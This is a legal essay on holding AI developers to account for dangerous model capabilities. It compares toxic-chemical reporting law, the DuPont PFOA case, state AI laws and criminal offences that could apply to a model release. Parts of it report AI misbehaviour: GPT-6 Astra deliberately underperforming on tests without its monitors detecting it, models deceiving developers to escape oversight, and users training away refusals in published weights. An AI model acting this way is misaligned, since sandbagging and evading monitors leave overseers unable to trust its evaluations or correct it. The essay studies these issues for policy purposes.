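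The evidence should reliably link the effect to the chemical, though it need not establish how large the risk is. Preliminary results from an unfinished study can be enough, as can a single case of cancer or a single death if the circumstances strongly implicate one chemical or a few. Weak evidence can also become reportable when combined with other evidence. In EPA's example, dizziness among a group of exposed workers becomes reportable when early experiments show that the chemical affects the nervous system.

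A risk is "substantial" if it is of considerable concern, given how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For cancer, birth defects and similarly grave effects, EPA gives little weight to exposure and treats a chemical's presence on the market as sufficient evidence of exposure. For acute poisons, it uses the dose that kills half the test animals. If that dose, when swallowed, is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result regardless of exposure. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, whether it should report depends on how many people might be exposed, and above 500 the lethality result is not reportable. A regulator could sort the results of biology tests on AI models into similar bands, although those tests are far less standardised than lethal-dose tests.

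Companies may not weigh a chemical's economic or social benefits when they decide whether its risk is substantial. Under a similar AI law, a developer could not cite the benefits of open weights to justify not reporting a risk, though it could still cite them in defending against a charge of recklessness.

### Deadlines and what EPA already knows

EPA now interprets "immediately" to mean within 30 calendar days. Until 2003 it meant 15 working days. In an emergency, such as a spill that seriously threatens people's lives, the company should telephone as soon as it learns of the incident.

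The exception covers a company with "actual knowledge" that the Administrator has been "adequately informed". The wording favours EPA, because reasonable support triggers the duty to report but only actual knowledge removes it. A company that only assumes EPA has been informed must still report. EPA does not ask companies to report papers in scientific journals, news stories, or results that confirm a well-established effect. Telling a state agency is usually not enough unless the state is running a federal programme on EPA's behalf.

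### Ordering companies to test

Section 8(e) does not require anyone to run a study, but section 4 lets EPA order tests. EPA must require testing if it finds that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that too little information exists to judge its effects, and that testing is necessary to provide that information. It can also order tests for other purposes, such as reviewing a new chemical.

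EPA needs some reason to suspect a chemical before it can demand the tests that would show whether the suspicion is right, unless it makes an alternative finding about production and exposure. If companies make a chemical in substantial quantities, it reaches the environment or people on a large scale, and information is lacking, EPA must require tests even without any sign of harm. It has to do this by formal rule, whereas for a suspected risk it can also use an order or a consent agreement.

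Manufacturers, processors, or both carry out the tests, using methods that EPA prescribes. They can appoint one company to test for all of them, and a company that relies on someone else's results may have to share the cost.

An AI statute could copy the quantity-based finding by requiring capability evaluations for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The regulator would not first have to suspect that a model was dangerous, and a developer could not stay ignorant by declining to test. A reporting duty like the one in section 8(e) would then apply to the results.

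### Penalties for silence

The Act makes it unlawful to "fail or refuse" to submit a required report. Section 16 (*Penalties* in the U.S. Code) sets out three levels of punishment.

| Level | Required mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | None | $37,500 per violation, before inflation adjustments, with each day a separate violation |
| Basic crime | Violating the Act "knowingly or willfully" | One year in prison and $50,000 for each day |
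| Endangerment | Violating the Act "knowingly and willfully", and knowing that the violation puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury | 15 years in prison and $250,000, or $1 million per violation for an organisation |

To impose a civil penalty, EPA has to show only that the company had reportable information and did not report it. The company's state of mind still affects the amount of the penalty, because EPA must consider "the degree of culpability."

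The basic crime covers people who act "knowingly *or* willfully", so a defendant need not have known that staying silent was illegal. If a court followed *International Minerals*, an executive who withheld a study while understanding what it showed could be guilty without knowing that section 8(e) existed.

In 2016 Congress added the endangerment felony, which applies to someone who violates the Act "knowingly and willfully"; the older crime requires only "knowingly or willfully". If "willfully" has its usual meaning in the felony, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. RCRA's version of the offence does not require that proof. Congress also applied the Clean Air Act's rules on what an individual must have known to the felony, and these are much like RCRA's.

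Prosecutors would find it hard to convict a company of this felony for failing to report, because they would need to show that the failure itself, and not just the chemical, put someone in imminent danger. They might be able to show this if a prompt report would have led EPA to close a poisoned well. Criminal cases under the Act are rare, and nearly all have concerned PCBs, asbestos or lead-based paint.

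### DuPont and PFOA

The biggest case under section 8(e) was a civil case against DuPont. Since 1951, the company had used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that stays in the human body for years, to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Nakayama's (2005) enforcement memo, in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, sets out what EPA believed the company had learned.

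In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. In 1987 it learned that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own community guideline of one part per billion. Further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this. DuPont reported neither finding.

Acting under the plant's hazardous waste permit, EPA even requested "known toxicological information" about PFOA in May 1997. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 data.

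The agency finally saw the data in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, sent it the company's documents. In 2004 he also sent blood results for twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an average of about 5 in the general population. EPA filed two complaints that year. DuPont then handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which the agency found three unreported studies of rats that had inhaled related chemicals.

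EPA alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). It had to show only what DuPont had learned, when, and that DuPont had not told the agency. It did not have to prove that PFOA had made anyone ill. DuPont was prepared to argue that the human placenta data merely confirmed similar animal results it had already given EPA, and did not prove a substantial risk. EPA thought human evidence mattered more than animal evidence, and it had previously had no human evidence on this point. An AI developer could similarly argue that a worrying test result added little because the regulator already knew an earlier model could do much the same. The 1997 request was harder to dispute, because a company that is asked a direct question does not have to judge whether a risk is substantial before it answers.

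### The settlement and its critics

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on two environmental projects, a study of whether some of its products break down into PFOA and support for safer chemistry teaching in local schools. Nakayama, EPA's head of enforcement, said the payment was by far the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had obtained under any environmental statute (EPA, 2005). DuPont admitted no liability (Los Angeles Times, *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*). Its general counsel said the company could have fought for years but wanted to move on (CBS News, *DuPont Stuck With Big Teflon Fine*).

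Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* argues that the penalty was no reason to celebrate. DuPont paid less than 6 percent of the $183.8 million that EPA calculated as the maximum for the placenta data alone. That maximum was based on 7,204 days of not reporting the data, at $25,000 and later $27,500 a day.

Nakayama's memo explains the gap. EPA's policy reserved the full daily rate for silence that directly disrupted the agency's ability to deal with a serious risk, and no judge had ever imposed that rate under section 8(e). If a judge had found no direct disruption, the policy would have cut the figure to about $6.1 million. Civil penalties also had a five-year time limit. EPA would have argued that each day of silence was a new violation, but a judge might have rejected that argument and thrown the claim out, or accepted it and still counted only the last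 five years, for a maximum of about $16.6 million.

The drinking water claim had a different problem, because DuPont argued that the paperwork for an earlier settlement programme waived enforcement over contamination data. In 1991 EPA had invited companies to audit their old files and settle past failures to report on agreed terms, and by 1996 it had settled with 123 of them, including DuPont. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the programme's documents.

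Given those risks, $10.25 million was a defensible settlement but a poor deterrent for a company of DuPont's size. Using its standard methods for reporting offences, EPA concluded that DuPont had gained much less from the violations than it paid. Those methods may leave out the main benefit of not reporting, which is selling a profitable product for years without the regulator's attention. Still, Nakayama reported that companies had sent EPA noticeably more risk information since the first complaint, so the case seems to have had some effect.

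The time limit is the more serious flaw, because a company can escape penalties by withholding information for long enough. A legislature writing a similar duty for AI developers could start the time limit when the regulator learns of the information. The regulator would also need some way to discover withheld information. Companies had been required to report to EPA for two decades, yet the agency learned about the placenta data from a private lawsuit.

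### Reporting duties for AI developers

Three states require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents", but these duties generally arise later than the duty under section 8(e). California's SB 53 allows 15 days and requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same month, also has a 72-hour deadline and a reasonable-belief standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York and Illinois shorten the deadline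 to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The state laws' "reasonable belief" standard resembles section 8(e)'s "reasonably supports the conclusion", but the belief must be that an incident has occurred, not that a risk exists. Illinois's definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as a catastrophe to which a model contributed or an injury resulting from the theft of model weights. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape oversight, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A laboratory result showing that a model helps novices with biological weapons is not an incident.

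Other reporting duties may reveal such a result. In Illinois, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the day they release a model. Illinois and New York also require large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These duties come closest to section 8(e), but they require summaries of assessments, not a report of each worrying finding as it arrives.

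The state AI laws also carry smaller penalties than TSCA. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's cap is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and the firm's Illinois alert. A TSCA penalty of $37,500 a day can pass $1 million on the 27th day of failing to report.

The state laws are better suited to AI on confidentiality, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon could be dangerous to publish. EPA can generally publish the health and safety data it receives, whereas New York exempts incident reports from its public records law.

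The hypothetical developer would have had no incident to report when it published its weights, because nobody had yet used the model in an attack. But under an AI version of section 8(e), it would have had to report its biology results within 30 days of obtaining them. Its belief that the model fell below the statutory threshold would not have protected it from a civil penalty, because civil liability does not depend on mental state.

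But 30 days is too long for open weights, because the developer could publish them on the second day and report on the thirtieth. Section 8(e) also does not stop a company from selling a chemical once it has reported. An AI version would work better if the report were due long enough before release for the regulator to respond. A developer that released the model without reporting would then be liable from the day of release, a year before the attack.

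## How a developer's knowledge of a capability could be proved

EPA built its case against DuPont from the company's own studies. A prosecutor would look for similar records at an AI company, such as evaluation scores, safety memos, messages between staff, and reports from red-teamers, who try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model before its release. The largest developers publish some of this evidence. Their policies commit them to test new models and add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of danger, and they often announce the test results. Some of these announcements would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than others.

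### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic has a policy of this kind. In 2025 one of its thresholds covered models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, sufficiently far below that threshold. Its next leading model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers said that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. It released the model with those safeguards and kept testing.

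Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, and also if the company "could not rule out" that it had, meaning it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic would have had to apply the safeguards whether it thought the chance of a dangerous capability was 10 percent or 90 percent, so the decision to apply them is, on its own, weak evidence of what it believed.

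### What "cannot rule out" would prove

Knowledge under the Model Penal Code requires awareness of at least a high probability that the capability exists, which "we cannot rule it out" does not express. A prosecutor would need more evidence, such as an internal message that put the chance at 80 percent. An actual belief that the capability was absent would still defeat the charge, but a company that had written "we cannot rule it out" would struggle to convince a jury that it held that belief.

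The phrase is better evidence of recklessness. A developer that writes it is clearly aware of a risk, and a jury could regard even a modest chance of helping someone build a biological weapon as substantial. But the prosecutor must also show that the developer disregarded the risk without justification, and Anthropic tried to reduce it. It kept the weights on its own systems, protected them with more than 100 security controls, ran separate models that blocked dangerous answers, and paid outsiders to find ways around the blocks. A developer that published weights on the same evidence couldn't cite these protections, because anyone running the weights could leave out the blocking models.

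Whether the developer had "reason to know" depends on the facts it had, however it described them. A prosecutor would argue that a reasonable expert who saw the virus results and the red-teamers' reports would have inferred that the model had crossed the threshold. The defence would answer that the company's own experts had seen all of this evidence and had not reached that conclusion. This answer is strong if the experts were still working on the question, but weak if managers had told them to put off deciding until after the launch.

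All of this assumes that the law requires a developer to know its model crossed the threshold. The hazardous waste cases required less. In *Hoflin*, the case about buried paint drums, the jury had to find only that the defendant knew the waste had the potential to be harmful. A developer that cannot rule out a weapons capability, and has worrying test results in its files, knows roughly that much about its model. That knowledge could therefore support a conviction under *Hoflin* but not under *Staples*, the modified-rifle case, which required the defendant to know of the specific features that brought the rifle within the law.

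### OpenAI's firmer finding

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the top level of its scale for hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. By September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, the company believed that it was.

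OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen the problems during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

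Irregular, an outside evaluator, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on one set of challenges rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, and from 17 to 39 percent at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite".

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and repeated the Critical rating in its *Safety overview* (2026). If a statute had made it a crime to release a model known to have this capability, the developer's own dated statement would have been very strong evidence for the prosecution. The failures at the Elite level would not have helped the defence much, because the company reached its conclusion despite them. If OpenAI had released Astra on August 10 instead, the prosecutor would have had only a "cannot rule out" finding.

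The two sides would then argue about the safeguards. OpenAI believed they reduced the risk enough for release, and it planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. When the company tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A prosecutor would point to the other 8.5 percent, and the company would reply that refusals were only one of several layers of protection. To avoid this dispute, a statute should specify whether "capability" means what a model can do with its safeguards on or off. For published weights, only the safeguards-off definition makes sense, because users can train the refusals away.

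### The UK tests of December 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems without instructions on how to do it.

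Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

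A defence lawyer would have several objections to the test conditions. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It was also small, with no cloud services, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. That error matters if the legal standard resembles OpenAI's definition of Critical, which refers to "end-to-end" attacks, because the models skipped part of the first step. AISI's test otherwise fits the definition well, since the target was hardened and the models were given only a goal.

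Results like these are valuable in court because the tester has no product to sell. They prove that a model has a capability, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer knew about it when it acted. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, so the AISI results added little evidence of what it knew. Suppose instead that a developer had honestly rated its model harmless, and AISI then published results like these. If the developer ran the model as a hosted service, it would know about the capability from then on, and each day it kept the service running it would be deciding to do so with that knowledge. If it had published the weights a month earlier, the results would have come too late to prove what it knew at release.

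### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A developer accused of knowing about a capability may point to a test that its model failed. This evidence is stronger if the developer tried hard to make the model succeed, because the way a test is run can greatly change the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles unrelated to weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

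A developer can also miss a capability by giving the model too few attempts. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a developer that gives it only three attempts has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Short tests can also mislead. AISI let the leading models process up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, in a single attempt. Even after the Zero Energy runs, it thought that the Astra models were probably more capable than it had seen, and that better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

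A model may also deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it, so a developer can no longer treat a low score as conclusive. The experiments pushed the model to evade monitoring and therefore do not show that it deliberately underperforms unprompted.

A test score can also be too high, as OpenAI feared when Astra got its perfect score. An honest mistake about what a model can do is a defence to a crime that requires knowledge. A developer may make such a mistake by discounting a high score for a good reason or by relying on a low one. A prosecutor would try to show that the developer's belief was not honest, for example by proving that it gave the model three attempts in its biology tests but a hundred for the coding scores in its advertising.

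Some capabilities appear only after release, when users build better tools around a model, find new ways past its safeguards, or train published weights further on specialised data. Prosecutors normally have to prove what a defendant knew when it acted, so a developer would not be guilty of knowingly releasing a capability that someone else later added. But the developer may well have known that the capability would be easy to add. A statute could deal with this by defining a model's capabilities to include whatever a competent person could bring out with a stated amount of further training. The developer would then have to test for those capabilities, and the test results would show what it knew.

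### When no single employee knows

A company can know something only through its people. Under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, American courts hold companies responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes another approach, which looks only at the intent of senior officers. Both approaches work well when one person knows everything that matters, but in a large company that knowledge may be split among several people.

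*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case on this problem. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals on time. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The First Circuit approved the instruction and upheld the bank's convictions. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff when they divide up the work, and that this should not let them escape liability.

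Hagemann and Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that later readers had read too much into the case. The bank's offence also required willfulness, and the appeals court found evidence of it in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. There was also testimony that a head teller had known a withdrawal was reportable and had let it pass because McDonough was a good customer. On this view, the convictions never depended on adding together pieces of innocent knowledge.

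In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case about a government contractor's conflicts of interest, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was sceptical of proving a company's knowledge by combining what different employees knew. It threw out a verdict because the jury might have found knowledge this way even though none of those employees knew that anything was wrong. But it added that a company organised in a way that kept it from learning the truth could be liable for deliberate ignorance or recklessness.

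At the hypothetical developer, a biologist might know the test scores, a lawyer might know the statutory threshold, and an engineer might know that the weights will go online on Friday. Under the 1987 instruction, the company knows all three facts. The critics' objection is stronger here than it was for the bank, where the missing step was simple addition. Here, somebody has to judge whether a biology score amounts to "substantial help to a novice". If nobody at the company made that judgement, combining the facts does not supply it, and "reason to know" describes the company's position better than "knowledge".

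Prosecutors would rarely need the doctrine against the largest developers, because they have procedures for reporting safety findings to their leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A prosecutor could read the group's recommendation to the jury. The doctrine would matter more for a company with no such group, where safety findings might never reach the leadership.

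### The incentive not to look

If a developer tests thoroughly, records the results and reports them to its executives, prosecutors can use those records against it, while a developer that does none of this may have a complete defence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* makes a version of this objection about civil suits for injury. Companies already have commercial reasons not to investigate their products, since bad results can hurt sales and attract scrutiny. The prospect of being sued gives them another reason, because test records can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

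Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. Regulators make car and chemical manufacturers investigate risks they might prefer to ignore, and he sees no comparable regime for AI. He adds that society depends on AI companies to discover the risks, because they employ most of the leading experts. Some state laws now require large developers to publish risk assessments, which weakens his first point a little. His second point still holds, although AISI's work shows that a government can build some expertise of its own.

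The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. A hosted service can keep logs that show whether an attacker used it, whereas victims of an attack that used published weights may be unable to prove which model was involved. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish the weights, which is riskier. Ramakrishnan notes that a negligence rule partly offsets this, because a court may find the choice itself careless. He doubts that liability without fault would solve the problem, since evidence that developers knew of a danger would still increase what they paid.

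The objection is stronger against a crime that requires knowledge than against the civil suits that Ramakrishnan discusses. A negligence plaintiff can win against a company that didn't know of the danger by showing that it should have tested. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, claims that OpenAI cut planned safety testing from months to a week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. Good test records help the defendant in such a suit, but if the offence were knowingly releasing a dangerous model, a careful record of the danger would help only the prosecution.

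The same distinction limits a more optimistic argument. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records can reduce a responsible developer's liability, and cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records of risk management can have this effect. Such records would not help a defendant in a criminal case where care is not a defence. The paper also points out that American courts judge care by what is reasonable, even where a whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner was at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A developer that skipped tests recommended by a voluntary standard could lose a negligence suit in the same way.

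### How far the replies go

Willful blindness is the usual reply to the objection that a knowledge requirement discourages testing. The doctrine covers a developer that cancels its tests after alarming early results, but not one that never tests. It probably also wouldn't cover a developer that concluded only that it "cannot rule out" a capability, because the doctrine requires the developer to believe the capability is highly probable. Under a statute that required knowledge, a badly advised company might try to put off reaching a firmer conclusion for as long as possible.

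A "reason to know" standard would remove most of the benefit of stopping there. Prosecutors could rely on the results the company already had, without proving what anyone concluded from them. The standard could even reach some developers that ran no dangerous-capability tests. For example, a developer has good reason to suspect that its model can break into hardened networks if it knows that several competitors have announced that their models can, and that its own model has about the same general ability. But the standard still favours the company with the least information on file, and it may be too low for an offence with a long prison sentence.

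A law requiring developers to test their models would deal with the problem more directly. Failing to test would itself be an offence, which a prosecutor could prove without showing what the model could do or what anyone believed. A duty to report the results, like the one in section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, would also establish when the developer knew. The law would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, or let an independent tester choose them, because a developer could otherwise comply by running a test designed to find nothing.

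Ramakrishnan similarly wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, and to give outsiders the power to check that they do it properly. He considers extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors after a catastrophe, but doubts these would be enough. All of them depend on someone winning a lawsuit after the harm, when the company may be bankrupt.

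Anthropic found that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold, so even compulsory tests would sometimes fail to rule out a dangerous capability. A legislature could adopt the company's 2025 rule and require strict safeguards until the developer has shown that its model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving the question open. The rule would burden developers of harmless models that are hard to prove far enough below the threshold, especially developers who want to publish weights, because they could not keep the safeguards in place after release.

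## Existing offences that could reach a model release

The offence of "knowingly releasing a covered model" in the earlier examples is hypothetical. Today, a prosecutor would have to charge the developer with an existing offence, such as aiding a user's attack, recklessly endangering the public, supplying an illegal tool or breaking export rules. Each of these offences requires the developer to know something different.

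### Helping a user commit a crime

Someone who helps a criminal commit a crime can be guilty of that crime, but normally only if they intend to help. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal that ended in gunfire, the Supreme Court held that people who actively take part in a crime with full knowledge of what it involves have the necessary intent. The Court did not decide whether a gun shop owner has that intent if he sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the criminal will use it. A developer usually knows less than the shop owner, because it cannot tell which of its users is the criminal.

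Just Security contrasts two federal prosecutions of businesses. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty, and three more were convicted at trial. FedEx, according to its 2014 indictment, kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial without explaining why, so the case is weaker evidence of the law than a verdict. A company offering a general-purpose model looks more like FedEx, while one that strips out a model's refusals and advertises the result to fraudsters looks more like Backpage.

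The closest civil precedent is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms, and that recommendation algorithms had spread its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing, but the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no link to the attack. The justices added that greater assistance can make up for less knowledge of the crime, and vice versa.

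That sliding scale gives plaintiffs their best argument against an AI developer, because a model can supply expertise that an attacker lacks, whereas Twitter carried what the terrorists wrote. But a developer that published weights would still have known nothing about the particular attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court also unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels, even though Mexico alleged that they knew some dealers were breaking the law. It would be odd to treat the developer of a general-purpose model more harshly than those gun makers.

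State courts may be less forgiving when the crime is serious. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, applies the California case *People v. Lauria* (1967) to AI. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but he gave them no special treatment, and the court held that his knowledge did not make him a party to their crimes. Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, thinks developers would have a similar defence, even if occasional tragedies are foreseeable. But the court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for guilt in more serious cases, such as an answering service that knew its lines were carrying ransom demands or heroin orders. A company whose staff saw a user planning a massacre and kept serving him therefore could not safely rely on *Lauria*.

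Some statutes already accept knowledge or belief in place of intent. 18 U.S.C. §842(p) makes it a crime to give someone information about making a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use the information for a federal crime of violence. New York's criminal facilitation offences require only a belief that one is probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime. These offences are easier to apply to a hosted service with a suspicious user than to published weights, because the defendant must know or believe something about the recipient's intentions.

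Under the Serious Crime Act 2007 in English law, a person who does something capable of helping others commit offences can be guilty if he believes that at least one of those offences will be committed and that his act will help, even if he does not know which one. Acting reasonably is a defence. Because the Act requires a belief that a crime *will* happen, a developer that thought an attack possible but unlikely would not be guilty.

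### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how the country would react to a shooting there, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI and then expanded it to consider criminal charges.

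The state filed a civil suit on June 1, 2026, and was still pursuing it in late September (WFSU, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). No criminal charge against the company had been reported by then. Earlier in September, Uthmeier had proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). He may doubt that existing law is enough, or he may simply want a clearer offence.

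To convict OpenAI of aiding the shooting, prosecutors would normally have to show that someone at the company knew of the plan and wanted it to succeed. OpenAI told WPTV that it identified the account after learning of the attack. If that is right, no one at the company had seen the conversations before the shooting. Sheppard would like the law to treat a chatbot's help with an obvious criminal plan as the functional equivalent of a guilty mind, but she accepts that current law requires a human to have one.

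A school shooting in British Columbia raises a harder question about knowledge, because OpenAI knew of a problem with the attacker's account months in advance. The attacker, who killed eight people in February 2026, had told ChatGPT about plans for the attack. OpenAI had banned the account the previous June but did not alert the authorities, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). The ban is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted to help the attacker, and a duty to report credible threats would fit these facts better than the law on accomplices.

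Federal prosecutors seem unlikely to stretch that law for now. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they have no criminal intent. Just Security reports that he was speaking about digital assets but called the law "technology neutral". His remarks do not bind state prosecutors such as Florida's.

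### Reckless endangerment and risking catastrophe

Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". A developer must be reckless about the danger, but it need not wish to help an attacker or know who might be hurt, and nobody has to be injured. The Code classes the offence as a misdemeanour, and Pennsylvania's version carries up to two years in prison.

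This offence fits a model release much better than knowing endangerment under the hazardous waste statute, because it does not require the danger to be imminent or the defendant to be sure of it. The danger must still be real, and Pennsylvania courts have held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not enough. A developer could compare weights on a website to an unloaded gun, since they hurt nobody until an attacker uses them. The words "may place" help the prosecution answer this, as does the fact that weights, unlike an unloaded gun, can become dangerous through the choices of thousands of strangers.

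Prosecutors have been reluctant to bring such charges against technology companies. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Just Security concludes that a developer would probably have to ignore repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm before it faced this kind of criminal liability. That standard seems too generous to developers for reckless endangerment. It comes largely from *Knoller*, a murder case about a dog attack, and reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour of creating danger, requires less than murder. The standard may still predict well which cases prosecutors would bring.

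Section 220.2 of the Code includes the offence of "risking catastrophe", which means recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe "in the employment of fire, explosives or other dangerous means". The listed means include floods, collapsing buildings, poison gas, radioactive material and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". This offence is also a misdemeanour under the Code, but in Pennsylvania it is a felony punishable by up to seven years in prison.

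On its own, the last phrase could cover a model that can disable a power grid or help a novice make a biological weapon. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the other items. Here, the other items all do physical damage directly, whereas a model does damage through the people or machines that act on its output, so the phrase may not cover it.

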